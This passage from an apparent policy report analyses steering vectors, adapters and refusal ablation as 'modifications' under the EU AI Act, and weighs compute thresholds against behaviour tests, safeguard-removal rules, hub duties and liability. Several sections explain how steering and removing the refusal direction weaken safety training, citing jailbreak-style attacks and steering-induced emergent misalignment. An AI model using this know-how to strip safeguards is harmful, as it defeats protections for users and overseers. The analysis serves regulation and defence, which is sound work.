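Alexander Turner and colleagues introduced this technique in 2023 as activation addition, taking v from the difference between two contrasting prompts. Nina Panickssery and colleagues then developed contrastive activation addition, which averages over many pairs. Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, describe the procedure. Researchers write multiple-choice questions in which one answer shows a trait, such as flattering the user, and the other shows its opposite. They run the model on each question twice, once with each answer letter attached, and record the activation at that letter.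 Then

v = average of (activation with the trait's answer − activation with the opposite answer).

The two prompts differ only in the answer letter, so the subtraction cancels the question and leaves the trait. The refusal direction comes from the same kind of average, using harmful and harmless requests instead of the two answers.

Building a steering vector from 500 pairs of 100-token prompts on a 70-billion-parameter model takes about 1.4 × 10^16 FLOP, eight orders of magnitude below the one-third threshold. Applying the vector takes a few thousand extra additions per token, on top of the 1.4 × 10^11 FLOP the model already uses for each token.

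Researchers have used steering to make models more truthful, less inclined to flatter, or better at complex reasoning, and to shift their political leanings. But Li and colleagues also list studies that found it unreliable. The same vector can work well on some prompts and barely at all on others, it often fails on prompts unlike those used to derive it, and steering several traits at once works less well. Some comparisons cast doubt on whether steering is more effective than asking for the behaviour in the prompt. Studies cited in *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) found that steering can also make a model's text less fluent and lower its general ability.

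*The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) offers a geometric explanation for these failures. The model's loss curves sharply along some directions in the activations, so a small push along them has a large effect. The paper also reports that this curvature reveals directions that reverse a model's safety training, without anyone searching for an attack.

### Harmless aims, weaker refusals

Li and colleagues tested whether steering affects safety when nobody intends it to. They steered six chat models of 3 to 32 billion parameters with vectors for traits that have no explicit link to refusal, such as openness, flattery and self-awareness. Each model received 100 harmful requests, either alone or with one of two simple attacks. One attack forbade apologies and disclaimers, and the other made the model begin its answer with a set sentence. A language model judged the answers.

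Steering usually changed the share of unsafe answers by less than 15 percentage points when there was no attack, but increases of more than 30 points were common when there was one. The largest increase was 57 points and the largest decrease was 50. On the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, steering toward self-awareness raised the share of unsafe answers from 4 to 42 percent, and adding a simple attack raised it to 80 percent.

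The trait a vector represented did not reliably predict its effect. Steering toward flattery and openness generally made models comply more, but steering toward coordinating with other AI systems made them safer. The angle between the steering vector and the refusal direction was a better predictor. Under the attack that set the opening sentence, this angle explained at least 85 percent of the variation in the vectors' effects in five of the six models, but almost none in the smallest. Judging from the reported statistics, each model was tested with only nine or ten vectors, but five strong results are unlikely to be due to chance.

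The earlier two-number example shows how this happens. The refusal direction was r = (0.6, 0.8), and the average harmful request sat at (4, 5), which extends 6.4 along r. Suppose a vector for openness is v = (1, −2). Its dot product with r is −1, so adding it at a strength of 1.5 moves the request to (5.5, 2), which extends only 4.9 along r. This weakens the refusal signal, although nobody was trying to change the model's refusals.

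Removing the part of v that lies along r gives (1.6, −1.2). Adding this vector at the same strength moves the request to (6.4, 3.2), which still extends 6.4 along r. Li and colleagues tried this correction, and it consistently reduced the effect on safety. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* notes that it does not fully restore safety, probably because a single direction does not capture all of refusal. The paper's method instead learns which part of a steering vector harms safety and removes it, which preserved both the model's safety and the intended effect.

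Steering can also reproduce the effects of harmful training. Fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples sometimes makes it behave badly on unrelated subjects, which researchers call emergent misalignment. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) subtracted a base model's activations from those of a fine-tuned version and added the difference to the base model as it ran. The base model then also misbehaved on unrelated subjects, and its harmful answers were more actionable than the fine-tuned model's. Making the steering vector required fine-tuning, but the steered model kept its original weights.

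### One change, several packages

An adapter of the common LoRA type stores a change to a weight matrix W as the product of two thin matrices, B and A. When the adapter is loaded, the layer computes

Wh + B(Ah),

which equals (W + BA)h. Loading the adapter and adding BA to the weights file therefore give the same output, apart from tiny rounding differences. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, an adapter of rank 16 has about 131,000 numbers, compared with 16.8 million in W.

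Some of the edits described earlier would fit into an even smaller adapter. In the two-number example of a ROME edit, the matrix changed from rows (1, 0) and (0, 1) to rows (1, 0) and (1, 5). An adapter with B = (0, 5) and A = (0.2, 0.8) has the same effect. For the landmark's key (1, 1), the original matrix W gives (1, 1), A gives 1, and B adds (0, 5), so the output is (1, 6), the same as with the edited matrix. Refusal ablation also has an exact run-time equivalent under the conditions given earlier.

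A steering vector can also have the same effect as ordinary training. Many neural networks have bias terms, which are constants that a layer adds to its output whatever the input. A steering vector added at every token does the same thing, so someone could change a model's bias terms through training, or add the same change as a vector while the model runs, and get the same answers.

A system prompt is harder to class as a modification, because no formula turns its text into an equivalent weight edit that works for every input. Even so, prompts worked about as well as weight edits in some of the experiments described earlier, such as those on planting misinformation.

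*A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025) categorises such techniques for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service. The study is advice from outside experts and does not bind the Commission.

| Technique | Weights file | What the modifier can pass on | Classification by Pacchiardi and colleagues |
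|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning or quantizing the weights | Changed | A full copy of the model | Alters the model |
| Loading an adapter | Unchanged | A small file | Alters the model |
| Training vectors to place before the input | Unchanged | A very small file | Alters the model |
| Adding a steering vector | Unchanged | A few thousand numbers | Does not directly modify the model |
| Writing a system prompt | Unchanged | Text | Does not directly modify the model |

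Pacchiardi and colleagues count adapters as modifications, so they do not require a changed weights file. Their placement of steering is harder to defend. They count training bias terms as fine-tuning, which alters the model, but list steering among ways of sampling from a model. Adding the same numbers at the same point would therefore count as altering the model if they were stored as a bias, but not if they were applied as a steering vector.

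The classification also conflicts with their proposed starting point, which is to ask how far a modified model's behaviour differs from the original's. They exclude changes such as faster algorithms because the results are identical, but steering does change the results. They leave open how far the assessment should include system-level components, and an answer to that might resolve the conflict.

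### Models and systems

The EU AI Act distinguishes AI models from AI systems. A model such as GLM-5.3 becomes part of a system when someone builds a chatbot or a recruiting tool around it. The strictest duties for systems apply to those with a high-risk use. National authorities, rather than the Commission, mostly supervise these systems.

If a company writes a system prompt, Pacchiardi and colleagues would consider the system adapted but the model inside it unchanged. They take the same view of chatbots that remember a user's preferences between conversations, because the stored notes change only the model's input.

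The European Commission's 2025 guidelines do not define "modification". The Commission writes that fine-tuning is one way to modify a model, and that a downstream company may modify a model "with or without integrating it into an AI system". The general test concerns effects on the model, which steering could have, but it applies only to changes that already count as modifications.

The one-third criterion does not settle whether these techniques are modifications in law. Steering and prompting update no weights, so for a model without systemic risk the training compute counted for either is zero. Training an adapter updates the adapter's weights and presumably counts, but for a small adapter the compute is far below the one-third threshold.

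In a footnote, the Commission considers which company made the modification when two are involved. It recommends a case-by-case assessment and suggests that control of the model's weights may be an important factor. Its example is fine-tuning through an API, an online interface through which customers send data to a model on the developer's servers. The customer chooses the training data, but the developer holds the weights and may therefore count as the modifier.

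For run-time changes, this factor separates users of open models from users of closed ones. Someone who downloads an open-weight model and adds a steering vector controls the weights, even without altering them, and would be the modifier if steering counts as a modification. A customer who writes a system prompt for a closed model controls only the prompt. If the developer of a closed model offered steering as a setting, the developer would probably remain responsible for the result. But the footnote settles only who is responsible, and someone who controls the weights has not necessarily modified the model.

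The Commission treats a model as placed on the market when someone first makes it available in the EU through an API or inside a chatbot on a website. If steering produced a new model, offering it through a website would place it on the market, even if the model stayed on a private server.

A company can also become a model's provider without changing the model. If the original developer has clearly excluded the EU market, and another company builds the model into a system and sells that system there, the Commission considers the second company the model's provider, whether or not it uses prompts, adapters or steering vectors.

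### When a prompt creates a high-risk system

For systems, the AI Act's rules depend much more on purpose than on technique. Under Article 25(1), a company takes on a provider's duties for a system that someone else built if the system is high-risk and the company puts its own name on it, or makes a substantial modification after which it is still high-risk. Under point (c), the company also takes on those duties if it changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk so that it becomes high-risk.

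Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, a paper for the think tank CERRE, gives an example of point (c). A company licenses a general chat system and uses it to filter job applicants. Its tool sends the system a job description and a batch of CVs inside a prompt template, and returns a ranked shortlist with reasons. Recruitment is on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so the company becomes the provider of a high-risk system, even though the chat system has not changed. It must then manage risks, keep technical documentation and arrange human oversight, among other duties. These duties would not apply if the company used the same template to rank holiday destinations.

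The line is less clear when nobody builds a tool. Schnurr describes a company that gives all its employees a general assistant. Some personnel staff use it to summarise CVs or compare candidates, but still rank the candidates themselves. University lecturers might use one to draft exam questions and sample solutions. If either use were enough, many ordinary customers would become providers of high-risk systems. A system that plans and uses tools by itself could also end up performing a high-risk task that nobody assigned to it. Point (c) fits this case badly because it is written for situations where somebody chose the new purpose.

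The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) treats a system as intended for high-risk uses if its provider presents it as broadly useful without consistently excluding those uses. Excluding them in the terms of service is not enough if the marketing promotes them. Read literally, this could make a general chatbot high-risk from the start. Point (c) covers only systems that were not already high-risk, so it would then not apply to the recruiting company, and the question would be whether the company had made a substantial modification.

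The Act defines a substantial modification as a change that the provider did not foresee in its initial conformity assessment, the check that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements. The change must also either affect whether the system meets those requirements or alter the purpose for which it was assessed. Run-time changes can meet this test. Schnurr suggests that guidance should cover changes to the system as well as to the model, including "revised system prompts that unlock new capabilities" and changes to filters and other safeguards. By the same reasoning, a steering vector that made a certified recruiting tool less accurate for older applicants could be a substantial modification, even if no one considered the model itself modified.

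That test needs an earlier assessment for comparison. Schnurr notes that a general chatbot outside the high-risk category has none, so the test does not directly apply to it. Pacchiardi and colleagues reach the same conclusion about general-purpose models, which have no single intended purpose.

These duties begin to apply on 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service. Article 96 of the EU AI Act requires the Commission to issue guidelines on Article 25 and on substantial modification. In May 2026 the Commission was still preparing the Article 25 guidelines.

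### Should run-time changes count?

The best argument for counting them as modifications is that people could otherwise use them to avoid a provider's duties. If removing refusals from a systemic-risk model by editing its weights made someone a provider, that person could instead publish the original weights with a few lines of code that produce the same answers. Article 25 would not close this gap, because the Act's list of high-risk uses covers areas such as employment, education and law enforcement, and a general chatbot that has merely stopped refusing would probably fit none of them.

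California's vetoed SB 1047 avoided this problem by counting a copy of a covered model combined with other software as a derivative. A model combined with steering code would have qualified, and so would most chat applications. That breadth was tolerable partly because the bill put the duties on the original developer. A rule that treated everyone who made such a combination as a provider would cover a very large number of businesses that had only built a product.

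Schnurr similarly objects to reading "substantial modification" too broadly, because companies update AI systems constantly and a low threshold could discourage improvements. Since many small changes can add up, Schnurr suggests periodically checking their combined effect. Apple and Microsoft, both CERRE members, supported or contributed to the series and would benefit from a narrow reading. The objection is still sound for system prompts, which nearly every business customer writes.

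The original provider can also foresee prompts more easily than steering vectors or adapters, and the Commission treats foreseeability as relevant. Language models are built to answer prompts, so a developer assessing its model's risks has to consider hostile and careless ones. A developer that publishes its model's weights can foresee steering and adapters too, but it cannot test every vector or adapter that others might make. Li and colleagues found that even vectors with harmless aims can weaken refusals.

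Enforcement is difficult when steering happens on a private server, because outsiders can examine only the model's answers. It is easier when people publish their changes. An adapter or steering vector shared as a separate file is easier to inspect than a merged model, because it contains only the change.

An adapter should therefore count as a modification of the model, and Pacchiardi and colleagues already treat it as one. A different answer is hard to justify for a steering vector that someone distributes or sells access to, because it can consist of the same numbers as a trained bias. System prompts are better left to the rules for systems, which apply according to the product's purpose.

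## What could trigger duties instead of compute?

Lawyers and researchers have proposed several replacements for the one-third criterion. Duties could depend on how much a model's behaviour has changed, whether the modifier knowingly removed safeguards, what the original developer could have expected, who distributes the model, or what harm it causes. However, measuring compute also has real advantages.

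### The case for keeping compute

A compute threshold is easy to apply. Someone who quantizes a model knows without calculating anything that the change uses far less than a third of the original training compute, and can publish the copy without testing it or asking a lawyer. The European Commission says it will keep looking for other criteria, particularly ones that smaller companies could assess fairly easily.

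A threshold can also be useful without being accurate. Pistillo and Villalobos call thresholds a "simple and clean, albeit imprecise" way to select models for closer attention, and testing can later clear a harmless model selected by mistake. The European Commission's *General FAQ* presents the high threshold for modifiers as support for innovation. In *The regulation of fine-tuning*, Hacker and Holweg argue that compute alone is not enough, but they keep the one-third criterion as half of their own test, noting that benchmark scores and model size are also crude measures.

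This defence works better for original models than for modifications, because scaling laws do not link the compute used for a modification to the harm the modified model can do.

Pistillo and Villalobos propose corrections for techniques that save training compute. Regulators would assume a saving of up to ten times for a model trained to imitate another, and of 20 to 76 percent for a model enlarged from a smaller one. These corrections are based on how much capability a technique adds, and refusal ablation adds almost none. Even if regulators counted every operation ten times, a $5 ablation of a 70-billion-parameter model would fall nearly five orders of magnitude short of the one-third threshold.

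Compute is therefore a reasonable way to decide which original models matter, but a poor way to judge later changes to them. The table shows which changes each alternative would cover.

| Trigger | Merging | Refusal ablation | Knowledge editing | Quantization | Who pays first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured change in capabilities | If broad skills change | No | No | Only if the copy is badly damaged | Modifier |
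| Knowingly removing safeguards | If the modifier knows that a parent lacks them | Yes | Rarely | Rarely | Modifier |
| Developer must assume removal | Partly | Yes | No | Yes, for common formats | Original developer |
| Testing by hubs and hosts | Yes | Yes | Only by comparing files | Yes | Hub or host |
| Liability for harm | If harm follows | Yes, but hard to prove | Yes | If a defect causes harm | Whoever caused the harm |

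### Measuring the change in behaviour

The most direct alternative is to test the original and the modified model and compare the results. In work for the Joint Research Centre, Pacchiardi and colleagues describe two ways to do this.

One compares capability profiles. Testers estimate each model's level in four broad cognitive domains and add up the differences:

d = |o₁ − m₁| + |o₂ − m₂| + |o₃ − m₃| + |o₄ − m₄|,

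where o is the original model's level in a domain and m is the modified model's. Suppose the original scores (4, 3, 5, 4). One merge raises the first score to 4.5, and a later merge raises the third to 5.5. The distance d is 0.5 after the first merge and 1.0 after the second. Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer this sum to a measure that records only the largest single difference, which would stay at 0.5. With the sum, a modifier could not hide a large change by spreading it over several steps and skills.

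The other method compares answers question by question, using a measure called CAPA:

κ = (c − e) / (1 − e).

Here c is how often the two models give the same answer, and e is how often two unrelated models with the same accuracy would agree by chance. Suppose both models answer 80 percent of a set of four-option questions correctly. Unrelated models would agree on about 65 percent of the questions, with both right on 64 percent and both picking the same wrong answer on a little over 1 percent. If the models actually agree on 90 percent, κ is 0.71. κ is 1 for two models that always give the same answer with full confidence.

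Pacchiardi and colleagues favour comparing capability profiles, because the AI Act defines general-purpose models by their breadth, and comparing answers across every relevant subject would take an impractical number of benchmarks. But refusal ablation barely changes scores on standard tests, so the distance between the two models' profiles would be close to zero and the edited model would count as the original. Comparing answers to harmful requests would reveal the change. Pacchiardi and colleagues acknowledge that a model's propensities, and therefore its risk, can change while its capabilities stay the same. They suggest adding a propensity profile but leave it to future work, although it is the part that regulators of open-weight models would need most.

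Neither method would detect a knowledge edit that changes one answer among thousands. The distance formula also treats losing a skill the same as gaining one, so a volunteer who published a useless 4-bit quantized copy could count as the developer of a new model, while someone who published a flawless refusal ablation would not.

Any such test also needs a threshold above which a model counts as new. Pacchiardi and colleagues decline to give one, calling it mostly a policy choice that may require data on how many models each possible threshold would cover. According to Pistillo and Villalobos, a May 2024 draft of California's SB 1047 used a performance test, covering any model expected to do as well on common benchmarks as one trained with more than 10^26 operations in 2024. The final bill used compute and cost thresholds instead.

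Pacchiardi and colleagues expect the testing to be "moderately burdensome". Running 10,000 questions of 1,000 tokens each through a 70-billion-parameter model takes only about 1.4 × 10^18 FLOP, or under three hours at the Commission's assumed speed for one A100. But this is about 400 times the compute needed to estimate a refusal direction, and every modifier would have to run the tests, even if their change turned out not to matter. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025) point out in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* that nobody can apply such a criterion until after making the modification.

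One option is to base duties on signs that predict a change in behaviour and are easier to measure than the change itself. Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest quantizing several models to 8, 6 and 4 bits, measuring how their profiles change, and setting limits on the number of bits if it reliably predicts those changes. This might work for capabilities but looks less promising for refusals, because the 4-bit copies that Kadadekar and Kaya tested behaved differently depending on the rounding method. Pacchiardi and colleagues also list possible predictors for different kinds of change, but cost, compute and data do not apply to quantization, and the list has no entries for merging, refusal ablation or knowledge editing.

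### Making the removal of safeguards the trigger

Altering a model's safeguards could trigger duties instead. Williams and colleagues outline duties that would apply only to people who modify a model whose developer is already regulated. The duties would cover modifiers who "intentionally or knowingly altered" the model's safeguards in a significant way, or who had other reasons to think that a change could create unacceptable risk, such as a warning from the original developer. These modifiers would have to register with the authorities and show either that the risk is acceptable or that they have controlled it, for instance by keeping the model in a restricted environment.

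Hacker and Holweg propose a broader test. A modifier would become a provider if the change met the one-third criterion or if a structured review found that it had created major risks. The review draws on an engineering method that ranks possible failures by severity, frequency and ease of detection. They conclude that changing the weights responsible for refusals typically counts as a substantial modification, however little compute it takes. Unlike Williams and colleagues, they would apply this to any general-purpose model, though the duties for systemic risk would follow only if the change affected systemic risk.

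Both proposals would cover refusal ablation and merging in a model known to be uncensored. They differ on accidents. A person who merges in a harmless maths model and weakens refusals without noticing has not knowingly altered a safeguard, but the review that Hacker and Holweg want might find the problem. It could also identify a planted falsehood about a drug, even though planting it removes no safeguard. Ordinary quantization would rarely count under either proposal. Both would cover someone who builds a model to misbehave once quantized, but not a volunteer who quantizes it and unknowingly triggers the behaviour.

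The main difficulty with a rule on removing safeguards is that people also remove refusals for good reasons. Carleo and colleagues ablated code models to produce training examples for vulnerability detectors, and Hadley wants every leading open-weight developer to ablate its own model before release. The rule would put these researchers and developers in the same category as someone selling a tool for attacks.

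The problem seems manageable for research. A registration requirement would still allow the work, and a laboratory that keeps an ablated model on its own machines already has a restricted environment. The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used only for research or development before they reach the market. Publishing ablated weights is harder to accommodate, because the files that let other researchers check a result are also available to everyone else. Williams and colleagues suggest an exemption where the original developer has shown that its model cannot pose unacceptable risk even without safeguards. Many small models would probably qualify, and researchers could then publish ablated versions freely.

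Many kinds of refusal share one direction, so a security firm that ablates a model to make it answer reasonable questions about software flaws may also remove its refusals about explosives. The firm's good intentions do not change what the published model can do, which is a reason to consider what a modifier knew as well as what it intended. Such a firm may do better to train an adapter on security tasks, as David and Gervais did.

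### A ban that ignores compute

The EU already has one rule of this kind. The Digital Omnibus, which amended the AI Act in July 2026, prohibits AI systems that create child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. According to Mayer Brown, the ban covers images, video and audio. It applies to anyone who puts a system on the EU market to make such content, or without reasonable safety measures to prevent it, and to anyone who uses a system to make it. Providers had until 2 December 2026 to comply.

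This rule applies regardless of training compute or who trained the model. A website operator who offers an image generator with its safeguards removed lacks reasonable safety measures, whether the removal involved new weights, an adapter or a steering vector. The rule therefore doesn't require deciding which run-time changes count as modifying a model.

But the ban covers systems, so a person who uploads only weights or an adapter may fall outside it. It is also easier to write than a similar ban for text, because almost nobody has a legitimate reason to make sexual images of a real person without consent, while chemists and security researchers need much of the information that could help an attacker. Lawmakers could still apply the requirement for reasonable safety measures to companies that sell access to the most capable models, without listing forbidden answers.

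### Requiring the original developer to plan for removal

Another approach is for original developers to assess the effects of changes below the one-third mark. The European Commission's guidelines seem to imply this, though they do not state it, because otherwise nobody would have to assess those changes. Under the guidelines, safeguards do not take a model out of the systemic-risk category, and the Commission describes only changes above the one-third mark as unforeseeable to the original developer.

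On this reading, a developer that wants to publish the weights of a systemic-risk model would have to assess it as if it had no refusals. It could ablate and test the model itself before deciding whether to release it. Williams and colleagues recommend that the law explicitly require developers to consider how others might modify their models, and suggest safety margins to allow for likely modifications. In the EU, the details would belong in the Code of Practice, which sets out how providers can meet their duties, rather than in the guidelines, which determine who has those duties.

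This duty would cover refusal ablation, merges with uncensored copies of the same model, and common quantized formats, all of which the developer can test itself. It would do little about skills that a merge brings in from an unrelated model, or about knowledge editing, because a developer cannot know which falsehood someone will plant. It would also apply only to models with systemic risk, because the AI Act does not require other developers to assess such risks. Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, for example, is below the threshold for that category.

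The cost would fall on companies that can afford it. Ablating a model costs a few dollars, and developers of systemic-risk models already have to evaluate them. In a related argument about models that write code, Hacker and Holweg say that one developer can act at the source more cheaply than a thousand companies can act later.

Critics could object that the duty would discourage open release. If refusals do not count as a safeguard, the developer of a very capable open model has few others. It may have to filter its training data or keep the weights private, which would favour companies that sell access to closed models. Williams and colleagues warn that rules on original developers could strengthen those companies' position by encouraging them to restrict modification.

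The objection is strongest for models near the frontier. Developers of other models would mainly have to publish test results, many of which would support release. The British and American assessment of Kimi K3 showed that such tests are feasible.

The guidelines also allow an open-source licence to require users to verify their identity before downloading a model, as long as the check does not discriminate unfairly. But the licence must let those users pass the model on, so the check applies only to downloads from the original page.

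A smaller developer whose licence forbids people to remove safeguards, for example by ablation, might lose the open-source exemption from documentation duties. The Commission accepts licence terms that restrict dangerous uses, but it understands the right to modify a model as free of restrictions. The exemption doesn't cover systemic-risk models.

### Duties for hubs and hosts

Lawmakers could also give duties to sites such as Hugging Face, which are not providers of the models that others upload. Hacker and Holweg propose rules for AI hosting services similar to those for online platforms under the EU's Digital Services Act, including some moderation, public reporting and a way to flag harmful models. They also want a voluntary repository for original models and a registry of modified ones. Williams and colleagues leave duties for hubs to further research but describe a parallel in food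 law, which requires each business to be able to identify its supplier and its customer so that authorities can trace a contaminated ingredient in both directions. Similar rules for AI could require modifiers to record which model they started from and what they changed. A hub could enforce this by requiring uploaders to name a parent model, which most now leave out.

A hub could also test the models people upload. Running 400 harmful requests through an 8-billion-parameter model, with 500 tokens for each request and answer combined, takes about 3.2 × 10^15 FLOP, or 21 seconds on one processor at the speed the Commission assumes. If all 3.27 million public models on Hugging Face were language models of this size, 100 processors could test every one in about eight days. Judging the answers would take more compute, but compute would not be the main obstacle.

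Such a test would reveal missing refusals whether they resulted from ablation, merging or careless quantization. It would miss a planted falsehood, but a hub with the original weights could compare the two files and find that only one matrix had changed.

Uploaders might move elsewhere, and a hub that feared penalties might remove legitimate research. Requiring hubs to test and label models instead of deleting them would reduce both problems. A label would warn a company choosing a model for its customer service, though it would not stop a determined attacker.

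Companies that sell access to modified models are easier to regulate. A host such as Abliteration keeps the weights on its own servers, so it can check who its paying customers are, watch for misuse and withdraw access. Williams and colleagues consider many such measures impractical for developers of open models, who lose control once people download the weights.

### Liability for harm

Courts can also make people pay for harm after it happens, however much compute they used. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive explicitly covers software, including AI, and member states have until December 2026 to put it into national law. Hacker and Holweg explain that someone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then supplies it, becomes the manufacturer of the modified product. That person is liable only for defects connected with the part that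 changed. The directive covers death, injury, damage to consumers' property and loss of their data. Other harms, such as defamation, fall under national law, where the injured person usually has to prove fault.

This approach works well for knowledge editing. Suppose someone edits a model to state that insulin treats low blood sugar, a company sells a health chatbot built on that model, and a patient follows the advice and is injured. Hacker and Holweg recommend running the same tests on the original and the modified model. If only the modified model gives the harmful answer, the modifier is responsible. If both models give it, the original provider is responsible. If the modifier and the original provider both contributed, they may be jointly liable.

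Refusal ablation is harder to handle this way. The direct harm is usually done by a criminal using the model, and the victim may be a company whose losses the directive does not cover. Williams and colleagues found surprisingly few verified examples of harm from modified models, possibly because it is hard to prove that a modification caused the harm. The person who uploaded the model may also be anonymous or unable to pay. If that person supplied it as free and open-source software outside commercial activity, the directive does not apply.

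National courts may fill some of these gaps. In 2013, Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that Google could be liable for defamatory autocomplete suggestions if it failed to act after learning of them. Hacker and Holweg expect courts to apply similar reasoning to people who fine-tune generative models or make them publicly accessible. Liability can cover risks that no regulator thought to list, but Williams and colleagues note that legal doctrine develops slowly and may give modifiers too little reason to be careful before harm occurs.

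Liability also depends on what counts as a substantial modification. Hacker and Holweg argue that the term should mean the same thing in the AI Act and the directive, so that every new provider is also a new manufacturer. If courts defined it by the one-third criterion, merging two versions of one base model, ablating refusals, editing facts or quantizing would not make anyone a manufacturer. Hacker and Holweg's test avoids this result because it also considers consequences. Courts are free not to use the one-third criterion, since the Commission states that its guidelines do not apply to liability law.

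A duty on developers to expect the removal of safeguards could also help modifiers avoid liability. Under both the AI Act's definition and the EU's general product safety rules, a change is substantial only if the original assessment did not foresee it. If developers had to assess their models without refusals, a modifier could argue that the ablation was foreseen and so was not a substantial change. Liability could then shift back to the developer, since manufacturers can be responsible for failing to guard against foreseeable alterations. Lawmakers who wanted duties on both developers and modifiers would need to state that knowingly removing a safeguard is a substantial modification even when the developer expected it.
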